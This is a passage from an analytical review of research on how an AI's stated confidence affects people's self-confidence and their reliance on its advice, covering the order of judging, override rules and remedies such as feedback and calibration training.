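| | Person X | Person Y |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 70% | 58% |
| Average self-confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 3 | 15 |
| Switches to the AI's answer in a disagreement | 60% | 60% |
| Under-reliance, share of all questions | 9.6% | 13.4% |
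| Over-reliance, share of all questions | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Final accuracy | 76% | 71% |

Person Y is worse calibrated, rejects correct advice more often and accepts wrong advice less often, although both people behave identically when they disagree with the AI. To separate how people behave from how often they have the chance to behave that way, researchers would have to calculate how often each person kept their answer when the AI was right, and how often when it was wrong.

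In the peer role, the computer chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, the person's or the AI's. People with a higher ECE more often had their wrong answer chosen over the AI's right one (r = .573), but they also more often had their right answer rejected in favor of the AI's wrong one (r = .333). Low accuracy doesn't easily explain the second correlation, because less accurate people have fewer right answers that could be rejected. Some people's confidence may often have been low when they were right and high when they were wrong, which would give them a high ECE and often lead the computer to choose the wrong answer in both kinds of disagreement.

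A rough calculation suggests that the advised participants overrode the AI too often. Their first answers differed from the AI's on about 31% of questions. If they were right 64% of the time and the AI 80%, only the person was right on about 7.5% of questions, and only the AI on about 23.5%. That means the person was right in about a quarter of the disagreements. Participants' final answers still differed from the AI's on 12% of questions. Even if they kept every correct answer that the AI contradicted, more than a third of those overrides were mistakes.

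In such a task, anything that makes people keep more of their own answers is likely to lower accuracy, unless it mainly affects correct answers. The same rise in confidence could help in tasks where people are usually right when they disagree with an AI.

### Confident and hesitant AIs

A confident AI makes people override too often, and a hesitant one too rarely, only in comparison with people who see the same AI but whose self-confidence has not moved toward it. When an AI states higher confidence, people also need more confidence in their own judgement to override it. If the AI's average confidence rises by 10 points and the person's rises by 2, the person's confidence falls by 8 points relative to the AI's. They should then override less often than before, but more often than if their own confidence had stayed the same.

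This fits the earlier experiment on identifying cities from photographs, in which people adopted the AI's advice more often when the AI was more confident. If convergence happened there, it was too weak to cancel the direct effect of the AI's higher confidence.

The direct effect disappears when people stop taking the AI's numbers at face value, but the AI can still distort their confidence in their own answers. Suppose someone knows that an AI is right only 70% of the time when it states 90%, and rightly compares their own confidence with 70%. If working with the AI has raised that confidence from 65% to 72%, they will override it when they shouldn't. An underconfident AI can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time when it states 60%, and a person who knows this has good reason to be 85% confident in their own answer. If the AI's low stated confidence has reduced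 theirs to 78%, they will accept its answer when they should override it.

The more self-confidence affects the decision to override the AI, the more these shifts matter. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the AI's answer differed from theirs, they adopted it 81.8% of the time when their confidence had been at the lowest of five levels, and 35.9% of the time when it had been at the highest.

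The relationship held when the analysis controlled for whether the student's first answer and the AI's answer were right. But as the paper acknowledges, people's willingness to rely on themselves does not show that they do so at the right moments. The students' initial confidence averaged 3.66 out of 5, although only 37% of their first answers were right.

The 42% fall in the odds of adoption for each point of confidence allows a rough estimate of how much convergence might reduce accuracy. A rise of two percentage points on the income experiment's scale of 51% to 100% corresponds to about 0.16 points on a scale of 1 to 5. That would lower the odds of taking the AI's answer by about 8%, so someone who switches in 60% of disagreements would instead switch in about 58%. With disagreements on 31% of questions, convergence would change about one decision in 150. Some of the additional overrides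 would be right, so the net loss would be about one correct answer per 300 questions.

This estimate applies a correlation from 27 students to a different task, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. Still, it suggests that a shift as small as the one in the income experiment would do little damage on its own. A larger shift, or one concentrated on questions where the AI is unusually unsure, could do much more damage.

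### How the AI's own confidence limits the damage

Borrowed confidence does less harm if the AI's confidence clearly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers calculate the final accuracy of someone who uses the override rule perfectly and has the same confidence *h* on every question. If the AI's accuracy is *θ*, the person's final accuracy is:

$$h\,[\theta\,\Phi(r)+(1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)]+\theta\,[1-\Phi(r)]$$

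$$r=\frac{\operatorname{logit}(h)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta)}{d}-\frac{d}{2}$$

*d* is the AI's metacognitive sensitivity. It is the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and logit means log-odds. Φ(*r*) is the chance that the person rejects a right answer from the AI, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the chance that they reject a wrong one. The first part of the formula covers questions on which the person keeps their own answer and is right, and the second part covers questions on which they accept the AI's answer and it is right.

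To test the theory, Li and Steyvers had 110 people judge which of four colours was most common in a moving display of dots. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answers. The researchers randomly assigned them to five AIs that differed in accuracy and sensitivity. Before seeing the AI's advice, participants were right 55% of the time on average.

The table compares their results with the formula for someone whose true accuracy is 55%. In one column this person knows their accuracy, and in the next they believe it is 70%. AUC is the area under the type 2 ROC curve for the AI's confidence.

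| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Formula, self-confidence 55% | Formula, self-confidence 70% | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 77% | 78% |

If the AI's confidence is uninformative (an AUC of 0.5), being overconfident by 15 points lowers a person's accuracy by 11 points, because they always override an AI that is better than they are. The loss is about two points at an AUC of 0.76. It almost vanishes at 0.99, because the AI's confidence is then very high when it is right and very low when it is wrong, which makes the decision easy even for someone who misjudges their own ability.

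Participants' actual accuracy rose with the AI's sensitivity, as the formula predicts. The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people as much as the best of the more accurate AIs. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that information about an AI's sensitivity could help people decide when to trust it, since high stated confidence can raise trust even when the AI is wrong.

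The theory suggests that a loss of sensitivity in the person should also lower accuracy, because the override rule compares the two confidence levels directly. The experiment did not test this, because it varied the AI's sensitivity, not the person's.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that confidence helps only when it is informative. The researchers combined people's answers with those of language models on a task of telling real neuroscience abstracts from altered ones. Adding a person always improved the result if the method weighted answers by confidence, but not reliably if it ignored confidence. In an image recognition task, ignoring confidence made no difference to teams of people and machines, which the researchers attribute to the classifiers giving high probabilities to most of their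 answers. A person whose confidence has converged with the AI's so far that they nearly always say 80% would create a similar problem.

### How well do people weigh their own confidence?

People apply the override rule imperfectly even before any convergence. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) measured how far they fall short in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. In two experiments, 89 people estimated the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and gave a final estimate anywhere between their first answer and the adviser's. A statistical model calculated the best final estimate from the information available to the participant.

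Participants moved about 36% of the way toward the adviser's judgement. Moving about halfway would have been best, because the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. More overconfident people gave advice even less weight and used it less well. If convergence raises people's self-confidence, it may therefore add to the tendency many already have to favour their own judgement.

People whose confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers were right also made worse use of advice, even when Zonca and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The link between overconfidence and use of advice is harder to interpret because overconfident participants were also less accurate. Both results come from comparing different people, so they do not show that changing someone's confidence would change how they use advice.

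The study also suggests that people adjust their threshold too little when confidence levels shift. Two of the advisers were as accurate as the participant but 20 points more or less confident on average. Participants should have discounted that difference, but in the first experiment they made only about two-fifths of the model's recommended adjustment. Telling people both averages in the second experiment did not solve the problem. If people also adjust too little for a rise in their own ratings, even a uniform rise would distort their decisions.

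Because participants rated their own answers before seeing the adviser's, comparing their first ratings with these two advisers would also test for carry-over.

### Choosing by confidence when people check AI output

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, applied the override rule to harder and more realistic judgements, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. They collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 items. The majority answer of three unassisted people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the language model Sonnet. On 12.7% of items, the majority was right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

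Shi and colleagues tested methods for choosing between the answers, including picking the more confident one, but these captured almost none of this potential gain. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and other settings, even the best method for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Recalibrating the confidence scores brought their average closer to accuracy but did not necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Correcting for a uniform shift in confidence is therefore not enough if confidence was already a poor guide to which answers were right.

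In one form of assistance, an AI divided each task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers, showing how confident it was. People given this help reported higher confidence, so the rule chose their answers more often. The combined result was 0.5 points less accurate than with unassisted people, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.7 to +0.6, so there may have been no real difference. The suggested answers themselves may also have raised people's confidence, and the comparison between assisted and unassisted people was observational.

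The assistance seems to have affected people's answers more than the choice between those answers and the AI's. On items that the language model Gemini got wrong, groups working with this assistance were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% for unassisted groups. Another form of assistance offered three possible answers but hid the AI's confidence. On items that Sonnet got wrong, groups with that assistance were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% without it. When people adopt the AI's mistake as their own answer, the override rule has no disagreement to settle.

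## Does it help to judge before seeing the AI's answer?

In most experiments, people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's are less likely to repeat its mistakes, but their overall accuracy usually stays about the same. If they also rate their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, that answer can't influence the rating, but the confidence the AI stated on earlier questions still can.

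### Which ratings are free of the AI's influence?

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) lists four ways to time an AI's advice: with the question, after the person has answered, on request, or after a delay. Some designs show the advice only when it contradicts the person's first answer. Advice shown with the question counts as AI-first here, since the person has no chance to answer alone.

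| When the AI's answer appears | Rating that this answer cannot have influenced |
|---|---|
| Before the person answers, or with the question (AI-first) | None |
| After the person answers (human-first) | Confidence in the first answer |
| Only when the person asks for it | Confidence in answers given without asking, probably the ones people felt surer about |
| Only when it differs from the person's first answer | Confidence in the first answer, if people rate it before learning whether the AI disagrees |
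| After a delay | None, unless people give a rating during the wait |

AI-first order leaves no unaided answer to compare with the AI's, but Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, found a way to estimate how often people adopt advice in this order. Their participants identified objects in distorted photographs, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI. If people are right on a share *θ* of images when alone, and take the AI's answer with probability *α* whenever their own would have differed, their accuracy on images the AI gets right should be:

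$$\theta+(1-\theta)\,\alpha$$

If people are right 60% of the time alone and 80% of the time with correct advice, *α* is 0.5. The full model also allows for differences between people and between images. It can estimate how people tend to behave, but not the confidence a particular person would have reported on a particular question.

When people rate their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, the rating directly records their confidence in their own judgement, though what they have already seen from the AI may still influence it.

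| Rating | First question with the AI | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | Free of influence from the AI's ratings | Open to carry-over from earlier questions |
| After seeing the AI's answer | Open to influence from the AI's answer and confidence on this question | Open to both kinds of influence |

Participants in the income experiment by Li and colleagues always answered first, yet their self-confidence still moved about two points closer to the AI's confidence. When the advised group then saw the AI's answers, their ratings moved another five points closer. Answering first therefore keeps the five-point shift out of people's first rating, but not the two-point shift. This helps only if people compare that first rating with the AI's. If they use their final rating instead, they count the AI's answer twice.

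### Do people make fewer mistakes when they answer first?

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an early and influential experiment, found that judging before seeing the AI's answer helps when the AI is wrong. It analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the questions.

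Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others worked with one of three designs meant to make them think first. They either answered first and revised after seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to get it, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Answer first, ask or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
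| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three designs more than tripled accuracy on questions the AI got wrong, but people working without an AI did much better on them. Overall accuracy was almost the same as with an immediate suggestion, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The figures imply that they answered about 67% of those questions correctly, compared with 72% when the suggestion appeared immediately.

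The researchers found no difference between the three designs, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting for the AI's suggestion or having to ask for it. The benefit may depend on the person. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy thinking hard gave a fully correct answer 11% of the time with these designs, compared with 2% when they saw suggestions immediately. For other people, the rates were 6% and 3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

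People who first judge a case correctly can still give a wrong final answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to read witness statements from three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Participants also saw a fictitious AI's assessment of each case, which contradicted the evidence in the last one. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

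But when the people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong answer and could respond to it, only 43% gave the right assessment. In the AI-first group, 34% were right at the equivalent step, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Of the 74 people who had judged first, 10 ended with the AI's wrong assessment, 32 with the right one and 32 with "medium". The wrong advice seems mainly to have made people less certain of a correct judgement. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. After seeing the AI's three mistakes, 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others were right in all three cases.

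In experiments by Tejeda and colleagues, it made little difference to accuracy whether participants judged an image before or after seeing the AI's answer. The experiments used AIs that were less accurate than people, about as accurate, and more accurate. With help from these AIs, participants got 57%, 62% and 68% of images right, respectively, when they saw the AI's answer first, and 56%, 61% and 65% when they judged first. Participants learned the right answer after every image, so they could work out when to trust the AI in either order. The order might matter more for people who never get feedback.

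*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) is the most direct recent test. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge before seeing an AI's recommendation, to judge after seeing it, or to work without an AI. The trainees read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. Half of the 12 AI recommendations were deliberately misleading.

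| | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the recommendation was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Right when the recommendation was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading recommendation completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the recommendations were misleading, the human-first group did about as well as people without an AI, while the AI-first group did worse. In contrast, participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study lost much of their unaided accuracy even with designs that made them think first.

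The AI-first group also answered twice, with a prompt in between to reread the question, so the human-first group's advantage did not come just from answering twice. People who answer first work out an answer without help, commit to it and then compare it with the AI's, but the experiment can't show which of these steps protects them.

### Showing advice only after a disagreement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested less common ways to time advice. In three experiments, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time.

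In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer either with every pair of faces or only on request. They requested it for 27% of pairs. Their overall accuracy did not detectably differ between the two designs. People followed the AI's advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, and they did so mainly when it was correct.

In the second experiment, with 77 people, the AI's answer was always visible, but in one version people saw its score for how similar the faces were only if they requested it. They requested the score for 13% of pairs, and then followed the AI *less* often. Kokje and colleagues think people ask for an answer when they are undecided, and for a score when they already doubt the answer.

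In the third experiment, 86 people each judged 40 pairs without an AI, 40 with the AI's answer on the screen, and 40 in a human-first design, where they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their own. The table compares the two AI versions, using percentages calculated from the researchers' reported shares of each type of decision.

| | First answers, before any advice | Final answers, advice only after disagreement | Answers with advice always visible |
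|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 88.3% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Right when the AI was right | 89.4% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 74.4% | 62.4% | 71.7% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between answering before seeing the AI's advice and seeing the advice first. Answering first led to better accuracy when the AI was right and worse accuracy when it was wrong. Both differences were statistically significant and ran opposite to the usual finding that answering first protects people against wrong advice.

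Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this design reduced over-reliance. They found that people gave in to wrong advice on 0.9% of all questions when they answered first, compared with 2.1% when advice was always visible. But the second figure includes people who would have made the same mistake without the AI. In the human-first version, people made the AI's mistake on their own on another 1.9% of questions, and the AI never contradicted them. The fairer number to compare with 2.1% is therefore the total, 2.8%, which the researchers also report.

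One possible explanation is that an AI that shows advice only when it disagrees is harder to ignore than one that labels every pair. Participants knew how the system worked, so on the questions where no advice appeared, about 85% of the total, they could still tell that the AI agreed with them. If agreement raises people's confidence in their own judgement, such a system could produce carry-over even though it rarely displays advice.

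After each disagreement, participants rated their confidence in their final answer from 1 to 7. The four possible outcomes differed in how often they occurred and in how confident participants were.

| Outcome of the disagreement | Approximate number of answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 160 | Higher than after either kind of error |
| Rejected right advice (error) | 140 | Lower |
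| Accepted right advice | 200 | No higher than after errors |
| Accepted wrong advice (error) | 30 | Lower |

People who kept their answer were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Among people who switched, confidence did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers. This could be because people who keep their answer still rely on what they saw in the faces, while those who switch rely mostly on the AI, which gave no confidence rating. However, the comparison among switchers is weak because only about 30 switches were to wrong answers.

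Kokje and colleagues interpret people's low confidence after accepting correct advice as scepticism toward the AI. Some hesitation was reasonable, because the AI was right in only about 64% of disagreements. The researchers didn't collect confidence ratings when the advice was always visible, so the experiment can't show whether judging first changed people's confidence.

### Does the order change people's confidence?

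Yan's results suggest that judging first changes people's answers much more than their average confidence. With misleading recommendations, average confidence was 69% in the AI-first group and 70% in the human-first group. The AI-first group was overconfident by 32 percentage points and the human-first group by 17, and this difference came almost entirely from the accuracy of their answers.

Almost all of the difference in overconfidence therefore came from the difference in accuracy. Yan also found that average confidence in right answers was 77% in both groups. For wrong answers, it was 63% in the human-first group and 65% in the AI-first group. Judging first made people right more often, but it made them only slightly better at recognizing when they were wrong.

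These ratings applied to final answers, and the recommendations seem to have given no level of certainty, so the ratings cannot show whether judging first affects how far people's confidence moves toward an AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) comes closer. In that study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI estimated the likelihood of each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw its estimates from the start, and eight saw them only after making their own diagnoses.

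Radiologists also rated how likely each finding was. For findings they marked as present, this rating was their confidence in the diagnosis. The next table covers only those findings.

| Findings the radiologist marked as present | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged it too: average rating | 89% | 90% |
| AI flagged it too: distance from the AI's estimate | 15 points | 16 points |
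| AI did not flag it: average rating | 75% | 77% |
| AI did not flag it: distance from the AI's estimate | 33 points | 35 points |

Seeing the AI's estimates first did not detectably bring the radiologists' ratings closer to those estimates. In the income experiment, however, people's average final confidence was only three points from the AI's average. Averages over many questions can be close even when individual ratings are not, so the two results differ less than they seem to. The radiologists may also have had more evidence of their own, and their instructions warned them that the AI's figures might not be true frequencies.

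With so few participants, the study could have missed a difference of several points. It also can't rule out carry-over. From the second X-ray on, both groups had already seen the AI's estimates for earlier ones, so any lasting influence could have affected both groups.

The radiologists could say that they would ask a colleague for a second opinion, which the researchers treated as a sign of low confidence. These responses may reveal more about their confidence than their ratings do. When they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and the human-first group 6%. For findings that needed immediate care, the rates were 22% and 9%. Disagreeing with the AI may therefore have unsettled people more when they saw its view first, even though their stated likelihoods hardly differed. However, the estimates are imprecise, and some radiologists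 never asked for a second opinion.

The AI's flags also seem to have influenced diagnoses more than small differences in its estimates did. In the AI-first group, radiologists marked 20% of findings with an AI estimate just below 60%, and 48% of those just above it. The human-first group's rates were 25% and 40%. Since that group made nearly all of its diagnoses before seeing the flags, much of its increase probably reflects real differences between the findings. The extra increase in the AI-first group is better evidence of the flags' influence. People may therefore respond more to a label based on an AI's confidence than to the number itself.

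### What does answering first cost?

The evidence that judging first takes more **time** is weak. The radiologists took about 190 seconds per X-ray on average in both orders, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a difference of a minute. In Yan's experiment, the AI-first group took slightly longer, perhaps because it was also prompted to reread. A compulsory wait, like the 30 seconds that Buçinca and colleagues tested, does add time.

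People may still *feel* that answering first slows them down. On a seven-point scale, radiologists rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 when they answered first and 4.2 when they saw the AI's answer first. They also described the AI as useful on fewer X-rays when they answered first (17% compared with 36%), though this difference could be due to chance (p = .11).

**Attachment to the first answer** is a better-documented drawback of judging first. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%. Since they still disagreed with it on 11%, the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of those disagreements. If the reference diagnoses are reliable, these radiologists would have done better to reconsider more often. But the reference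 diagnoses were majority votes among radiologists who often disagreed with each other.

Non-experts were much more willing to switch. They took the AI's answer in 44% of disagreements in the face-matching study and at least 60% of the time in the income experiment. The difference may be due to the radiologists' expertise, or to the effort of going back through a long list of findings to change one. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), earlier research found that experts who judge first are less likely to use an AI's advice, even when it is more accurate than they are.

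Order also matters when people are forming an opinion instead of answering a factual question. *First Impressions* (2026) examined how AI summaries of customer reviews affect what people think of a product. The summaries had the most influence when people saw them before the reviews. When people saw the summaries afterwards, they often didn't change their opinion.

**Rejecting right advice** is the main risk of this attachment. Whether it outweighs the protection against wrong advice depends on how often the AI is right. In Yan's experiment, judging first raised accuracy by about 16 points when the recommendation was misleading. When it was right, the best estimate, adjusted for how well people did beforehand, implies a loss of about 4.5 points. If the AI is right on a share *θ* of questions, the average gain in points is:

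$$16\,(1-\theta)-4.5\,\theta$$

Judging first helps overall as long as the AI is right less than about 78% of the time. This break-even point is very uncertain because the estimated loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the true loss were about 12 points, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, judging first would help only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. At the lower end, there would be no loss, and judging first would help however accurate the AI was. Yan's misleading recommendations were also written to be persuasive, and an AI's ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot.

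Judging first has another drawback if people have already picked up some of the AI's confidence. It keeps the current advice from affecting their confidence rating for their first answer, but it makes that rating matter more. The more weight they give to their first answer, the more an inflated rating can affect the final decision.

### Could the order affect later self-confidence?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether answering first reduces the effect of an AI's stated confidence on how confident people are in their own judgement later, when they work without the AI. Answering first could plausibly weaken or strengthen that effect.

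Seeing the AI's answer first could increase the carry-over from the AI's confidence to people's own, by making it harder for them to tell their ideas from the AI's. Someone who finds the AI's answer convincing may believe they would have thought of it themselves. In the income experiment, participants' first answers matched the AI's on 69% of questions and their final answers on 88%. People who saw the AI's answer first could treat most of that 88% as evidence that they are as good at the task as the AI.

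But judging first could increase carry-over, because people state their own confidence, see the AI's next to it, and repeat this comparison dozens of times. If people converge because they imitate the ratings they see, this may be an effective way to teach them the AI's usual level of confidence.

Yan's experiment comes closest to testing this. It measured people's confidence before they saw an AI, then randomly assigned them to judge before or after seeing the AI's answer. About two weeks later, they answered six new questions without an AI. They also rated their confidence on those questions, but the article reports only their accuracy. Accuracy was 47% in the human-first group, 41% in the AI-first group and 45% among people who never had an AI. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2 to 14 points).

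Analysing the later confidence ratings could show whether seeing the AI's advice before or after judging has a lasting effect on people's general self-confidence. In their first experiment, Agudo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their ability, before and after they judged the three cases. They do not compare these ratings between the two orders, but their data are public. Neither study varied how certain the AI said it was, so neither dataset could show people's confidence converging on a particular level.

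A full test would repeat the three stages of the income experiment, without feedback, in four groups. Two groups would judge before seeing the AI's answer, and two would see the AI's answer first. In each pair, one group would use an AI that states high confidence and the other an otherwise identical AI that states low confidence. Both orders should require the same number of answers, as in Yan's experiment.

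The AI-first groups would otherwise give no unaided answers in the middle stage, so the researchers should mix in some questions without advice for every group. Ratings on those questions would show whether carry-over builds up while people work with the AI, and the final stage would show whether it lasts. If answering first reduces carry-over, people's self-confidence should differ less between the high- and low-confidence AI conditions when they answer first.

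Such a test would need many more people than one that only asks whether an AI's confidence carries over. Suppose the AIs average 65% and 90% confidence, and the resulting gap in people's later self-confidence is four points when they see the AI's answer first but two when they judge first. If people's average confidence has a standard deviation of about five points, the experiment would need roughly 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this two-point difference. Adjusting for each person's confidence in the first stage could cut that number considerably.

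## What reduces the convergence, and can it be put to use?

Feedback on people's own answers is the only remedy researchers have tested for its effect on convergence. The other remedies aim to help people judge their own accuracy or use an AI's advice better, and they could do either without reducing convergence.

### Feedback on one's own answers

Feedback gives people direct evidence of their own accuracy, so they should depend less on indirect signs such as the AI's confidence. This is probably why convergence in the income experiment was weaker among people who received feedback.

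However, 40 questions with feedback give only a rough estimate of a person's accuracy. If someone's true accuracy is 64%, the share they get right out of 40 will typically differ from it by about 8 points. Someone who is usually 90% confident can therefore learn from the feedback that they are overconfident, but they can't detect a two-point shift toward the AI's level. Even after 400 questions, the typical error is more than two points.

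The feedback also has to be about the person's own answers. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Leah Chong and colleagues in which people became less confident in themselves when the AI's accuracy fell. The AI's mistakes led to more wrong joint decisions, and the negative feedback on those decisions lowered people's self-confidence. If people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, they can check their own record separately from the joint one.

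At work, feedback often comes late or only for some decisions. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) point out in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that doctors often start antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive, and that lenders learn whether a customer defaults only if they grant the loan. A lender who is overconfident about whom to reject may never learn which rejections were mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest telling people how well others do at similar tasks, which would not require knowing the outcomes of their own decisions, but the experiment did not test this.

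### Practice and reflection

When current outcomes are unavailable, people can practise on old cases with known answers. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared such practice with two other ways to improve people's calibration. They first tested 241 people without an AI, using the same kind of income question as Li and colleagues.

| Method | What people did | Accuracy compared with no training | Calibration (ECE) compared with no training |
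|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Practised on 20 extra profiles, saw the right answers and a chart of their confidence against their accuracy | Better | Better |
| Think the opposite | Named reasons why their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence | Better | Better |
| Betting | Staked up to 10 coins on each answer | Better | No detectable difference |

People found thinking the opposite more mentally demanding than the other methods. Those who had no training were the worst calibrated, but they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the feedback and think-the-opposite groups rated theirs, so people may not notice that they need help.

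Ma and colleagues suggest that the bets were too small to motivate people, since 10 coins were worth only five cents. But the bets also gave people no reason to distinguish between levels of confidence. Someone whose chance of being right is *p* and who stakes *x* coins at even odds can expect to gain:

$$x(2p-1)$$

This is positive whenever *p* is above 50%, so the most profitable stake was always 10 coins, whether the person was 55% or 95% sure, and larger prizes would not have changed that.

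The researchers then gave 57 people the feedback training before they answered 20 questions with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Another 60 people worked with the AI but received no training. The trained group was better calibrated and, when they disagreed with the AI, more often chose the answer with the higher confidence. They made fewer errors when the AI was right, but not detectably fewer when it was wrong, and their accuracy in disagreements did not clearly improve.

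Practice could explain much of the benefit. The trained group had seen the answers to 20 extra profiles, and their first answers were more accurate than the other group's. When the AI was right, Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as under-reliance, so better first answers reduce under-reliance even if people treat advice as before. Ma and colleagues did not test whether training kept people's average confidence from moving toward the AI's.

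However, trained people made more errors than untrained people when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right, because they followed the more confident answer more consistently. People who learn to compare confidence levels therefore depend more on the AI's confidence being a good guide to whether it is right.

Asking people to reflect on confidence without telling them how accurate they are seems to do less. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested six kinds of decision support for planning meals with diabetes, with 18 people in each group. One group had to enter their own confidence and estimate the AI's. This group's engagement rose (p = .006), but their accuracy (p = .67) and trust in the AI (p = .42) did not detectably change.

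In another group, people saw the AI's confidence alongside an estimate of their own, and their accuracy improved (p = .004). These tests compare each group with itself at an earlier step, so they do not show that either design is better. Neither test measures whether people's confidence converged on the AI's.

People can also change how much they rely on an AI without getting detectably better at judging their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, feedback about their own thinking made people hand less of their work to an AI assistant. But the five groups did not detectably differ in how accurately they predicted their test scores (p = .22) or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (p = .66).

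### Changing what the AI shows

Hiding the AI's confidence would leave people no stated level to converge on. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues showed 50 people an AI's answers with its confidence and 44 people only the answers. Everyone answered and rated their own confidence first. The two groups' calibration did not detectably differ, so the experiment gives no sign that the AI's stated confidence had a large effect on people's self-confidence.

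But the study could easily have missed a small effect. Each person answered only 20 questions, and expected calibration error is too noisy to detect a shift of about two points. Comparing the two groups' average self-confidence would be a more direct test, because both groups saw whether the AI agreed with them, but only one saw how confident it was.

Hiding the AI's confidence would also deprive people of useful information. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, show how much people's decisions can depend on it. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After choosing an answer, participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles.

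Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence was "well calibrated", but by only 2 points where it was "miscalibrated". Fregosi and colleagues apply these terms to individual answers. An answer counted as calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Each participant saw eight calibrated answers, seven miscalibrated answers and five with medium confidence.

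The experiment therefore compares labels that always pointed people in the right direction with labels that always misled them. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and by this definition those answers are miscalibrated. Making a real AI better calibrated should help much less than the 18-point difference suggests. The puzzles also differed between the two sets, and everyone solved them in the same order.

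People did follow the AI's confidence labels. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the reported odds imply that they rejected its advice roughly 35% of the time if its confidence was high and 85% if it was low. The researchers measured people's confidence in their own answers before and after the advice, but did not test whether it moved toward the AI's confidence.

Better-calibrated AI confidence would probably not prevent convergence. The AI in the income experiment was already well calibrated on average, and people's confidence still seems to have moved toward the AI's.

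Explanations may not solve the problem either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, students' average confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale). It rose to 3.81 when they saw explanations, but their answers were no more accurate.

### Learning to discount a misleading AI

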